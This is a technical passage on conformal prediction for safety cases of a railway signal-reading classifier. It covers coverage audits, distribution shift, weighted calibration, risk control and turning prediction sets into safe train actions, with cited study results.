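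The collected stop signals also have to resemble those that trains will meet. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that per-class calibration carries over to a new setting only if the scores within each class are exchangeable with the old ones. Signals staged in a depot during a sunny week would probably fail this condition. So would stop signals that the developers found by searching the reader's own logs for the answer "stop", because that search leaves out the stop signals that the network misread. The interlocking's records of which signals were at stop are a much better source.

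### Testing for weak spots

If the developers know which conditions matter, they can count misses in each one. They also need to find conditions they have not thought of, and several common measures do this badly. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) tested the measures on synthetic data with eight input features, only one of which affected the noise. Each measure had to distinguish two sets of predictions using 1,500 test cases. One set had intervals of constant width, so its coverage varied widely around the 90% target, while the other had ideal intervals with 90% coverage everywhere.

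| Measure | Constant-width intervals | Ideal intervals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average coverage gap across clusters of similar inputs | 1.6 points | 1.4 points | Misses the problem |
| Coverage in the worst slice of the input space | 74% | 79% | False alarm on the ideal intervals |
| Correlation between interval size and coverage | 0 | 0.02 | Misses the problem |
| Braun and colleagues' measure | 9.1 points | −0.5 points | Correct on both |

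The average gap failed because clustering on eight features did not separate the easy cases from the hard ones. The worst slice looked bad even for ideal intervals because a search over many slices will find one with many misses by chance, and it was still misleading with 50,000 cases. Measures based on interval size cannot detect anything when every interval has the same size.

For their own measure, Braun and colleagues train a second model to predict, from the input, whether the prediction set contains the true answer. If coverage is the same everywhere, no model can beat the constant prediction of 90%. If a model beats it on cases held out from its training, coverage must vary, and the size of the improvement estimates how much. In the invented example, the estimate of 9.1 points was close to the true average deviation of 9.8. A weak second model underestimates the variation, so a result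 near zero does not prove that coverage is even.

They then compared conformal methods on 12 datasets with numerical answers. The methods designed for conditional coverage came closest to it, but better conditional coverage often meant larger prediction sets.

The signal reader's developers cannot apply this test directly at a miss rate of 0.05%, because 6,000 signals would contain about three misses, too few for a model to learn a pattern from. They could temporarily lower the threshold to give 95% coverage, which would produce about 300 misses, and look for what those have in common. For any condition they find this way, they would need to count misses on fresh signals at the real threshold, because the search tends to pick out conditions that had many misses by chance in the first sample.

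### Trust scores

Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, tried to identify the cases in which a network is confident and wrong, using a score computed outside the network. This trust score is the distance from an image to the nearest training image of any other class, divided by the distance to the nearest training image of the class the network chose. For example, glare might bleach a stop signal so that the network calls it clear with probability 0.99. If the image is closer to a training image of stop than to any training image of clear, the score is below 1. Kaur and colleagues let the threshold vary with both the network's confidence and the trust score, so such an image would tend to get a larger prediction set.

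On ImageNet with a 90% target, the method cut the average coverage gap across bins of confidence and trust from 6.4 to 4.4 points. The gap was much larger across bins of confidence and the true answer's rank in the network's list, where it fell from 33 points to 24. The average set grew from 4.3 answers to 22.4. The method did better on a dataset of scenes with many rare classes, where it cut the gap across confidence and trust bins from 5.6 to 1.7 points and made the sets smaller. On photographs of skin conditions, it raised coverage for the worst-served skin type from 86% to 87% without using skin-type labels.

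*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) replaces the distance ratio with a model that estimates how reliable the classifier is on each input, and calibrates groups of cases with similar estimates. Either method could help the signal reader include "stop" in more of its prediction sets for stop signals, but neither guarantees coverage for those signals, because a group of low-trust images contains all five aspects.

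### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor should ask for coverage in each condition that bears on a hazard, with the number of cases, the number of misses and an upper confidence limit on the miss rate. The conditions can include the system's action, such as letting the train proceed. The developers should choose the conditions before the audit and state how they corrected for the number of them. If they calculate 20 limits at 95% confidence each, for example, they should expect about one to be wrong.

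The simplest correction divides the allowed 5% chance of error by the number of conditions. The table shows this correction applied to an audit of stop signals in four conditions.

| Condition | Stop signals audited | Misses | Upper limit without correction | Upper limit corrected for four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 9,000 | 0 | 0.033% | 0.049% |
| Darkness | 9,000 | 1 | 0.053% | 0.071% |
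| Rain in daylight | 6,000 | 0 | 0.050% | 0.073% |
| Low sun | 400 | 0 | 0.75% | 1.1% |

Only dry daylight meets the 0.05% target after the developers correct for having looked at four conditions. Rain appears to meet it before that correction. The system missed no signals in low sun, but there were so few that the true miss rate could be 22 times the target.

Each condition would need 8,762 stop signals without a miss. If the developers examined 40 conditions and reported only these four, the correction should use 40, and each condition would need about 13,400 signals. Han and colleagues use a stricter correction for per-class thresholds, dividing the allowed error by twice the number of classes. Under their rule, each of the five aspects needs about 10,600 signals to get a finite threshold at the 0.05% target. They also proved that the number of signals needed per class must increase somewhat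 with the number of classes if all the thresholds are to be accurate at once.

The developers are unlikely to find 8,762 stop signals in low sun. They can exclude low sun from the operating domain, have the driver-assistance function assume stop whenever the sun is low, or record the 1.1% limit as an assurance deficit and argue that it is tolerable.

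## Justifying exchangeability and measuring the loss under shift

The limits from the audit of stop signals hold only if the audited signals resemble those trains will meet in service. Every other coverage figure for the signal reader depends on the same condition, so the safety case needs a separate claim that calibration signals and service signals are exchangeable.

A test can refute this claim, for example if a classifier can reliably tell calibration images from service images, but no test can prove it, because it covers signals that no train has read yet. The evidence for it is mostly records. The developers would show that they recorded ordinary services, chosen at random over a full year on the named line, with the same type of camera and lens that trains use in service. They would also keep a log of everyone who used the calibration images before the team set the threshold.

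### How exchangeability fails

Suppose the developers record all their signals between April and September. In December, more trains run in the dark. If only the mix of images has changed, and a given image still corresponds to the same signal aspect as in summer, this is a covariate shift. A replacement camera can cause a worse shift, in which the same image corresponds to a different aspect, for example if its colour filter makes a yellow lamp look the way a red one used to.

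Lawal and colleagues measured a seasonal change of this second kind with a low-cost sensor that estimates carbon monoxide on an Italian city road. They fitted models to data from before December, targeting 95% coverage. On held-out hours from that period, the four methods they tracked monthly covered 93% to 97% of true values. From December to March, monthly coverage was 86% to 93% for one conformal method and 69% to 74% for a Gaussian process. The good autumn results did not predict this drop.

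Developers can also break exchangeability themselves by reusing calibration data. Suppose they train 20 networks, calibrate each on the same 5,990 signals, and install the one with the lowest threshold because it gives the smallest sets. Each threshold alone has a 5% chance of missing more than 1 signal in 2,000. If the networks are equally good and their errors are independent, choosing the lowest threshold raises that chance to 64%. Real networks share many errors, so the true figure would be lower, but it is hard to say by how much. The developers can avoid this by using other images to choose the network, or by calibrating on about 12,000 signals, which gives 95% confidence that all 20 thresholds miss at most 1 signal in 2,000.

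A deployed system can also change its own later inputs. When the driver-assistance function slows a train, that train occupies its stretch of track for longer, and the train behind meets more signals at stop. Suppose the reader misses 1% of stop signals and none of the others. If the share of stop signals rises from 5% to 8%, its overall miss rate rises from 0.05% to 0.08%. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) discusses a related case, feedback covariate shift, in which the distribution of new inputs depends on the calibration data. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) describes the same feedback loop in teams of robots, where recalibrating a safety margin changes the robots' paths and therefore their later errors.

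Adversarial inputs are images that someone has altered to make the network fail. A vandal might stick a film over a signal lamp so that the network reads stop as clear. An image that had a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in the calibration set can then appear every time a train passes, so the calibration frequencies no longer matter.

### Forty runs are 40 units

Signals passed on the same journey are not independent evidence, and neither are images of the same signal. Suppose the developers record 40 journeys of seven and a half hours each. At 20 signals an hour and 12 images of each signal, they collect 6,000 signals and 72,000 images. The calibration set seems large enough, since the earlier calculation required 5,990 signals.

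The 150 signals in a run share a lens, a camera mounting and a day's weather, so a smear on the lens could raise all 150 scores. The developers can treat the runs as exchangeable, and perhaps the signals within each run, but they cannot treat signals from different runs as exchangeable with each other. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, call this hierarchical exchangeability. Their method gives each of K calibration runs a total weight of 1/(K + 1), split equally among its signals, and assigns the remaining 1/(K + 1) to an infinite score. With 40 runs, the infinite score has a weight of 1/41, or 2.4%. If the developers set a target miss rate below that, the threshold is infinite and every prediction set contains all five aspects.

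The rank argument gives the same figure. A run's score is the highest score that any true aspect received during it. A new run's score is equally likely to have any of the 41 ranks, so if the threshold is the highest of the 40 calibration scores, the chance that the new run contains a miss is 1 in 41. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (Clarke and Stellato, 2026) uses this form of guarantee to decide when to stop a long calculation. With c calibration runs, the method can guarantee success with probability n/(c + 1), where n is at most c. For 40 runs, the best possible guarantee is 40/41, however many images each run contains.

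A miss rate of 1 in 41 is nearly 50 times the signal reader's target. For the one threshold the developers install, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 14 runs contain a miss.

The rate per signal may be much lower, but proving that requires a limit on how many signals a bad run can affect. If a lens check took the reader out of service before it could miss more than 3 of the 150 signals, the average miss rate would be at most 3/150 × 1/41, or 0.049%, just within the target. The developers would then need evidence that the lens check works.

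Lawal and colleagues used sensor records from jet engines to measure how much coverage drops when the calibration unit is wrong. When they calibrated on whole engines that the model had not seen, the basic conformal method covered 96% of cases from new engines. When they drew the calibration records at random, so that each engine contributed to both training and calibration, coverage fell from 96% to 90% overall and from 90% to 78% in the worst band of remaining engine life. The intervals were also narrower, which made the faulty calibration look better. The signal reader's developers therefore need to assign each run entirely to training, calibration or audit.

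Each additional image also adds a chance of error. Suppose the driver-assistance function releases the brakes the first time a prediction set excludes "stop". With 12 images, independent errors and a miss rate of 0.05% per image, the chance of a wrong release at a stop signal is 0.6%. Clarke and Stellato describe the same problem in their calculations, which have hundreds of chances to stop too early, and they avoid it by calibrating one threshold on whole trajectories. The equivalent for the signal reader is to score each approach to a signal by its worst image.

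Runs are valid units only if they resemble future runs. If all 40 took place in one June, they sample one season of one year. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends the method to a group in which some cases already have labels. A new run would be such a group if the interlocking's records supplied the true aspects for its first hour.

### Two bounds on the damage

When exchangeability fails, the developers can still try to limit the damage. Let P be the process that produced the calibration signals, Q the process in service, and ε the threshold's miss rate under P. The total-variation distance d between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. A miss is an event, so

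miss rate under Q ≤ ε + d.

With ε = 0.05% and d = 0.01, the limit is 1.05%, and the miss rate can come very close to it. For example, if 1% of signals in service have a new type of lamp that the reader always misreads, and the rest are unchanged, the miss rate is 0.99 × 0.05% + 1% = 1.0495%.

The second bound uses the density ratio r, which says how many times more likely each case is under Q than under P. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) recalls the identity behind it: the average of any quantity under Q equals its average under P after multiplying each case by r. Let the quantity be 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. If r is never more than 4,

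miss rate under Q = average under P of (r × miss) ≤ 4ε,

which is 0.2% for the signal reader. In the earlier example, rain rose from 5% to 20% of signals, so r was 4 for rainy images and 0.84 for the rest. The miss rate roughly tripled. It would have quadrupled if every miss had been in the rain.

| Miss rate in calibration | Limit for a total-variation distance of 0.01 | Limit for a density ratio of at most 4 |
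|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 40% |
| 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 0.05% | 1.05% | 0.2% |

The additive bound is tighter only when the miss rate is above about 0.33%. At the signal reader's target, it allows 21 times the tolerable hazard rate because it counts every changed case as a miss. To keep the limit below 0.1%, the developers would need to show that d is at most 0.0005. A new kind of signal that makes up more than 1 in 2,000 of those in service would be enough to exceed this. Ruling out such a kind with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 signals from service, and if the developers had labels for those signals, they could count the misses directly.

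*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of the additive bound that measures the distance between scores instead of whole images. This can help a great deal, because a new camera changes every pixel, so the distance between old and new images may be close to 1 even if the network's scores hardly change. But the distance between scores would still have to be below 0.0005 for the bound to be useful here.

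The developers can use the multiplicative bound to plan for shift. If they accept a ratio of 4, they can calibrate for 1 miss in 8,000, which takes about 24,000 signals for 95% confidence and makes the prediction sets larger. But they also need evidence for the ratio. Suppose 300 of 6,000 calibration signals and 1,200 of 6,000 service signals were in rain. The estimated ratio is 4, but its 95% upper limit is about 4.4, which raises the limit on the miss rate to 0.22%. The calculation also assumes that only the share of signals in rain changed and that rainy images in service look like those in the calibration set. If a lamp type never appeared in calibration, the ratio for it is infinite and there is no bound.

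### Repairs and what they cost

If the developers know how the mix of images has changed, they can correct the threshold for it. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, introduced weighted conformal prediction, which gives each calibration score a weight in proportion to its image's density ratio w:

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (Σ w(xⱼ) + w(x)), where x is the new image.

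The new image's own share of the weight, w(x) / (Σ w(xⱼ) + w(x)), goes to an infinite score. The threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α. Coverage then holds on average if only the mix of inputs has changed, the developers know the ratio, and every kind of image in service could have appeared in the calibration set.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, resampling the test cases to create a known shift. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered an average of 82.2% of shifted cases over 5,000 trials. Weighting with the true ratio raised this to 90.8%, but coverage varied more between trials because the weighted threshold depends mainly on the few heavily weighted cases. A common formula for the effective number of cases is (Σ w)² / Σ w², which gives about 4,070 for the 6,000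 calibration signals in the rain example.

Keeping errors rare takes more calibration data than this suggests. A rainy image has a weight of 4, so its share of the total weight is 4/6,004, or 0.067%. That exceeds the allowed 0.05%, so the threshold is infinite and the train stops at every signal in the rain. The developers need about 8,000 calibration signals before rainy images can have smaller prediction sets.

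In the engineering benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, on the six datasets where they knew the true ratio, weighting raised average coverage under moderate shift from 91% to 95% and coverage in the worst subgroup from 83% to 92%. It did so partly by returning infinite intervals, which made up 26% of the total. Using the exact ratio raised that share to 28%, because the number of effective cases was small. Under severe shift, 85% of intervals were infinite on average, which is the right response when the calibration data contain no information about the new conditions. But the method does not always return infinite intervals in such cases. For concrete older than any in the training data, 3% of intervals were finite, and these covered only 67% of true values.

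Developers have to estimate the ratio. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) bounds the resulting loss of coverage by the total-variation distance between the real operating conditions and those that the estimated weights represent. This is the additive bound again, so a distance of 0.01 could reduce coverage by a full percentage point. Estimates also vary greatly between samples when the ratio has no upper limit, and *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* caps the weights to address this. However, according to *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), estimated weights can give a less variable result than the true ones in large samples if the calibration inputs also help to fit the ratio.

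*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that the weighted guarantee is still only an average over calibration sets. In *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts*, Jonkers and Ziegel (2026) account for uncertainty about the weights by putting a lower and an upper limit on each estimated weight, so that all the true weights lie within their limits with a stated confidence. They compute the widest band of forecasts that weights within those limits could produce. The bands widen as the shift grows and narrow as data accumulate. The method is for numerical forecasts, so it suits the reader's distance estimate better than its choice of aspect. Of these repairs, it is the most transparent for a safety case, because its output shows the uncertainty about the weights.

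Barber and colleagues' repair needs no density ratio. The developers fix the weights in advance, for example by giving recent calibration signals more weight than old ones. The loss of coverage is then at most

Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the data changes if calibration case i swaps places with the new case. Unlike the method of Tibshirani and colleagues, it keeps its full guarantee if nothing has changed. On Australian electricity data, it kept coverage near the 90% target through a period in which ordinary conformal prediction fell well below it. For the signal reader the price is too high. If each signal's weight is 0.1% less than that of the next more recent one, the weights add up to at most 999, and the lowest miss rate that gives a finite threshold is 1 in 1,000.

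Under label shift, the proportions of the aspects change, but images of each aspect look the same as before. A winter timetable with more stop signals would change the proportions, but it would not be pure label shift because winter also changes the light. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* credits the weighted method for label shift to Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021). The weight for each aspect is its new proportion divided by its old one, and the developers could calculate this from the interlocking's records. Separate thresholds for each aspect make the correction unnecessary but require the larger calibration set described earlier.

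To guard against deliberate attacks, the developers can calculate how much an attack of limited size could raise the true aspect's score and add that amount to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and an attack could raise a score by 0.04. Raising the threshold to 0.99 expands the set for the rainy image from {medium, caution} to {medium, caution, clear, low speed}, so the train slows more than it needs to. Cherenson and Panagou use the same method for feedback. They treat whole missions as the calibration units, bound how much a new safety margin could raise any mission's score, and add that bound to the threshold.

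Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, instead attack the calibration images. With a 90% target and a suitable calibration attack, coverage stays between 87% and 93% over a range of attack strengths in operation. A stronger calibration attack moves that range of strengths upwards without widening it. They also found that training the network on attacked images makes the sets smaller. A tolerance of three percentage points is far too wide for the signal reader. All these methods also assume a limit on the size of the attack, which a vandal with a sheet of film could exceed.

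*Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) allows for small changes to every case and arbitrary changes to a few. The small changes only make the prediction sets larger, but the arbitrary ones can leave no informative set that meets a strict target. If 1% of cases could change arbitrarily, the developers would have to cover 100.95% of calibration cases to guarantee 99.95% coverage in service. That is impossible, so every set would have to contain all five aspects.

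The developers could also use the network's own answers as provisional labels for unlabelled images from service. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, reduced the loss of coverage in this way on three standard image collections, though the prediction sets became larger. Their guarantee depends on how well the classifier performed on the original data and on a limit to the size of the shift. The approach is weakest where the signal reader most needs correcting, because a stop signal that the network confidently calls clear would enter the calibration set as an easy clear signal.

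### How much coverage systems have lost

Kasa and Taylor (2023), in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, ran the first large study of these losses for image classifiers. They took six networks from three families, used half of ImageNet's validation images to set thresholds for 90% coverage, and applied the same thresholds to other test sets. ImageNetV2 is a new collection whose makers tried to match the original as closely as possible. ImageNet-R contains drawings and other renderings. ImageNet-A contains photographs that people recognise but an older type of network, ResNet-50, gets wrong.

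The table shows coverage and, in brackets, the average number of answers per set. The simple score is the one used for the signal reader, and the cumulative score adds up probabilities instead.

| Test images | ResNet-50, simple score | ViT-B, simple score | ViT-B, cumulative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 89.9% (2.1) | 90.0% (1.2) | 90.0% (4.6) |
| ImageNetV2 | 80.9% (2.5) | 80.5% (1.2) | 87.7% (9.1) |
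| ImageNet-R | 50.4% (3.4) | 58.1% (0.95) | 83.6% (27.5) |
| ImageNet-A | 2.9% (3.1) | 48.6% (1.2) | 80.3% (16.4) |

ViT-B, the larger and newer network, generally lost less coverage. The cumulative score kept coverage higher by making the sets several times larger. Set size was a poor indicator of lost coverage. With the simple score, ViT-B's sets were smaller on average on ImageNet-R than on ordinary photographs, while their miss rate rose from 10% to 42%.

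With a 99% target, coverage on ImageNetV2 fell to 97%, and a training method that aims for smaller sets did no better. The miss rate tripled from 1% to 3%, whereas at the 90% target it roughly doubled, from 10% to 19%. Two targets are too few to establish a rule, but these results suggest that the factor by which misses increase grows as errors become rarer. If so, the signal reader's 0.05% could more than triple even on a dataset that resembles the original.

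Later studies have found similar or larger losses outside photography. *KMM-CP* (2026) tested predictions about molecules at coverage targets from 50% to 90%. On one dataset, coverage differed from its target by an average of 1.2 percentage points when the test molecules were chosen at random and 8.4 points when they differed in structure. On another dataset, this error grew from 3.5 to 45.8 points. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of the COVID-19 pandemic, compared score distributions before and after the change. In the tasks that failed worst, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions ranged from 0.68 to 0.96. The total-variation distance is at least as large as this gap, so the additive bound would have allowed almost any loss of coverage.

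Lawal and colleagues also found that the kind of shift mattered more than the method. Where new conditions lay outside the training range, the 11 methods that always return a finite interval covered 46% of true values on average, against a 95% target. Where the inputs overlapped with the training range but their relation to the answer had changed, coverage averaged 81%. The difficulty of choosing a Gaussian process's kernel on familiar data extended to other methods. Across the eight methods they tuned, how much a setting improved results on held-out familiar data was almost unrelated to its effect under severe shift (correlation 0.04).

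Lawal and colleagues recommend splitting the calibration and test data by the variable that will change in service. The signal reader's developers could calibrate on spring, summer and autumn runs and audit on winter ones, or calibrate on some cameras and audit on others. This would measure the loss under the kind of change they expect, though one winter may not represent others.

### Which deficits the developers can close

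More data would close the gap left by only 40 runs. In the worst case, where a bad run misses every signal, the developers would need 5,990 runs to be 95% confident of meeting the target. At seven and a half hours a run, nine trains with cameras could record that many in a year and cover every season. They would still sample only nine cameras, so the variation between cameras needs its own test. More data would also replace the reused calibration images with a fresh set and cover known but uncommon conditions such as rain.

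Design limits close other deficits with less effort. If the lens check limits a bad run to three misses, 119 runs are enough instead of 5,990. The developers can treat a replacement camera as a new release that needs its own calibration, and have the function assume stop at any lamp type missing from the calibration set. They can also exclude falling snow from the operating domain. Each limit depends on detecting the relevant condition, and a snow detector that misses snow 1 time in 10 leaves a tenth of the snowy signals inside the domain.

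Some deficits remain as residual risk, including shifts that nobody has listed, deliberate interference beyond the assumed limit, and changes in what an image means, which unlabelled images may not reveal. Monitoring and recalibration in service can shorten the time such a fault goes unnoticed, but the coverage guarantee does not protect the first trains to meet it. The safety case should therefore record, for each residual risk, which other barrier would catch the error. For an unlisted lamp type, that barrier is the driver, whose assumed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would also need checking for that lamp.

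## Turning prediction sets into safe actions

Coverage describes what the prediction set contains, but the train's safety depends on what the driver-assistance function does with the set. The argument from one to the other has three steps:

1. With probability at least 1 − α, the set contains the true aspect.
2. The action that the function chooses is safe for every aspect in the set.
3. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − α, the action is safe.

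Calibration and audits support the first step. The second step is a claim about trains, brakes and signalling rules, which labelled images cannot support. A safety case that argues directly from coverage to safety omits this second step.

### Testing the premise on the signal reader

The function acts on the most restrictive aspect in the set. This is safe for every aspect in the set only if the response to each aspect is also safe under every less restrictive one. Five aspects give ten pairs to check, and in most of them the more restrictive response only delays the train.

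Some pairs need a calculation. Suppose the function responds to low speed by holding the train at 25 km/h, and to caution by preparing to stop at the next signal. If the set is {caution, low speed} and the truth is caution, the train runs at 25 km/h without preparing to stop. Braking at 0.5 m/s², it needs about 50 metres to stop, and the claim assumes at least 200 metres of visibility, so the pair passes.

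The same train needs about 1,100 metres to stop from 120 km/h. If the reader first recognises a stop signal at 200 metres, the train can stop in time only if it is already travelling below about 50 km/h, so it must have slowed at the previous signal. A missed caution can therefore cause a train to pass the next signal at stop, even if the prediction set for that signal includes stop. So caution needs its own strict target, as stop does.

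An empty set has no members, so the premise is trivially true for any action, including full speed. The software needs an explicit rule to stop when the set is empty.

### Sets that cover everything

Vacuous sets, which always contain all five aspects, have perfect coverage. But at 20 signals an hour, with 5% showing stop, they would cause 19 needless stops an hour.

In *Can Conformal Prediction Obtain Meaningful Safety Guarantees for ML Models?*, Seferis, Burton and Cheng (2023) applied conformal prediction to state-of-the-art ImageNet classifiers to find out whether it remains useful at the levels that safety-critical systems require. They concluded that it failed to deliver the required guarantees. They also connected the result to top-k accuracy, which is how often the network's k most probable answers include the correct one.

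A short derivation gives one such connection. Suppose a single threshold fills each set in order of probability. A set with at most k answers can then contain the truth only if the truth is among the top k. So whenever the truth is outside the top k, either the set misses it or the set has more than k answers. Misses make up at most α of cases, which gives

share of sets with more than k answers ≥ 1 − top-k accuracy − α.

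In the earlier calibration test, the signal reader's top answer was right on 896 of 1,000 images. The table uses that figure, the 0.05% target, and invented values for the other rows.

| k | Top-k accuracy | Minimum share of sets with more than k aspects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.6% | 10.35% |
| 2 | 97.5% | 2.45% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0.65% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.05% |

To reach these minimums, a score would have to enlarge sets only when the network was wrong. In practice, the threshold also enlarges the sets of many images that the network classified correctly.

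Newer models produce smaller sets. According to *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction through Input Transformations* (2025), a small older network with 69.9% accuracy on ImageNet needed an average of 1.50 answers per set for 80% coverage with the simple score. ViT-H-14, a much larger network with 88.5% accuracy, needed 0.85, so some of its sets were empty. But the highest target in that comparison was 95%, which allows 100 times as many misses as the signal reader's target of 99.95%. By the formula, ViT-H-14 would have to return more than one answer for at least 11.4% of photographs to reach 99.95%.

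Better scores cannot remove that minimum either. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) chooses sets to minimize the share that contain more than one answer, and often reduces it by a large fraction, but the minimum for k = 1 still applies because it depends only on the network's accuracy. Wrong labels add to the problem. If 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, even a perfect network appears to be wrong on 0.1% of images, and the sets have to grow until they cover half of those errors too. The 2023 conclusion therefore probably still holds for ImageNet. The problem is less severe for the signal reader, whose sets can never have more than five aspects, but a strict target still has to come with a measured rate of needless stops.

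Large prediction sets can be unreliable as well as uninformative. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) used sketches of ImageNet objects to test models that classify images by matching them to text. The sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time, but those with more than 100 answers did so only 59% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. Few images fell in that group, so the figures are rough, but they still support a cap on set size. For example, the signal reader's function could treat any set of four aspects as stop, even if stop is the one aspect missing from the set.

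### Signals that the detector never finds

A real signal reader has to find the signal in the image before it can classify it. The railway study by Andéol and colleagues applied conformal prediction to this first step. It used 1,395 images from videos of 25 French lines, with 300 to choose a detector, 700 to calibrate it and 395 to test it. Before calibration, only 10.6% of the detector's boxes contained the whole signal. After calibration for a 90% target, 92.1% did when the method added a fixed number of pixels to each side, and 89.4% did when it added a fraction of the box's width or height. The second version more than doubled the average area of the boxes.

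These percentages count only signals that the detector found. Andéol and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that a guarantee on a few boxes is worth little if the detector misses many signals.

The restriction can even make a poor detector look good. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023), a longer study by the same team, used 3,414 images from 41 videos to compare guarantees for detected signals with guarantees for all signals in an image. The table shows how many times longer the sides of the boxes had to become, on average, to meet a 10% limit. Average precision measures the quality of the original detector, and higher is better.

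| Detector | Average precision | Detected signals only | All signals, counting whole boxes | All signals, counting area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m, as supplied | 0.23 | 1.35 | Impossible | Impossible |
| YOLOv5m, retrained on railway images | 0.36 | 1.33 | 13.06 | 12.25 |
| DETR, retrained on railway images | 0.42 | 1.61 | 3.36 | 2.16 |
| DiffusionDet, as supplied | 0.45 | 1.53 | 3.22 | 1.56 |

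YOLOv5m needs the smallest correction in the first comparison because it draws few boxes and those are accurate. It is the worst of the four once missed signals are counted. No margin met the limit for the version as supplied, because enlarging boxes doesn't help on images where the model drew none.

### Conformal risk control

The last two columns of the table come from conformal risk control, which bounds an expected loss instead of the miscoverage rate. The developers define a loss between 0 and a maximum B for each case. They also need a setting λ that enlarges the sets, and the loss must never rise as λ grows. They then choose the smallest λ for which

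(total loss on the n calibration cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra B allows for the worst possible loss on the new case. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the method gives the same sets as ordinary conformal prediction. In the railway study, the loss was either the share of signals not wholly inside a box or the share of their area left outside the boxes.

For the signal reader, the loss could be 1 when the set omits a true stop or caution and 0.1 when it omits any other true aspect. With 9,999 calibration signals and a limit of 0.0005, the total calibration loss can be at most 4. That would allow, for example, three missed stops or cautions and ten other misses, whereas ordinary conformal prediction would allow four misses of any kind.

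Like marginal coverage, the method's guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so the installed λ may do worse. The developers cannot include the harm of needless stops in the loss, because that harm rises as the sets grow. Including rare disasters takes a lot of data. If one kind of error has a loss of 100, the limit of 0.0005 requires at least 199,999 calibration signals. Andéol and colleagues think it unlikely that conformal prediction alone can achieve a low enough risk.

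*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) extends the method to the whole detection chain. It first sets the confidence level above which the detector reports an object, then sets the margin for the boxes and the threshold for the class labels in parallel. Earlier theory did not cover this case because both later settings depend on the first. In *Sequential Conformal Risk Control for Safe Railway Signaling Detection*, Andéol and Masséna (2025) applied the method to railway signals. They noted that earlier guarantees usually covered only localization and sometimes classification.

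The steps in a chain have to share one error budget. If the signal reader's developers split the 0.05% equally among finding, locating and classifying, they would need about 18,000 signals without a failure to support each step's share with 95% confidence. Testing the complete chain against the full 0.05% would take only about 6,000, so the sequential method is better for setting the thresholds than for proving the final claim.

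### Cropping a runway

In a camera-based landing system, one network finds the runway and crops the image to it, a second locates features such as the runway's corners, and a third stage computes the aircraft's position from them. The position becomes unreliable if fewer than three corners are visible, so the crop has to contain the whole runway. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) studied the first stage. They trained two small detectors on 11,546 synthetic images and tested them on 2,315 images, some of them real.

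The detectors scored 96.9% and 98.1% on the usual measure of precision, which rewards overlap between the predicted box and the true one. The scores fell to 0.8% and 1.3% when a detection also had to contain the whole runway. Zouzou and colleagues then calibrated the boxes, allowing a miss rate of 30%. The boxes' sides grew by 11% to 16% on average, and 73.9% to 77.1% of boxes contained the whole runway. The stricter precision score rose to 52.7% to 56.9%, while the usual one fell slightly, to 92.7% to 96.7%.

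The improvement is large, but about a quarter of the crops still cut off part of the runway. A lower permitted miss rate would reduce that share but make the boxes larger. A larger crop is not always safer, because resizing it introduces errors when the next network locates the corners, so the premise about safe actions is harder to defend here than on the railway. A landing system therefore needs evidence of the error in the aircraft's computed position, and runway coverage is one factor in that error.

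### Guarantees for each action

The signal reader's rule is a special case of a general one for cautious decisions. Score each action by how well it turns out under each possible answer, and choose the action whose worst score over the prediction set is highest:

action = the a that maximises the minimum of u(a, y) over all y in the set.

Suppose the function scores 10 for the correct speed, 7 for running one step slower than necessary, 2 for a needless stop, and −1,000 for running faster than the signal allows. For the set {medium, caution}, the worst possible score is −1,000 for acting on medium, 7 for acting on caution, and 2 for stopping. Caution has the highest worst-case score, so it is the chosen action.

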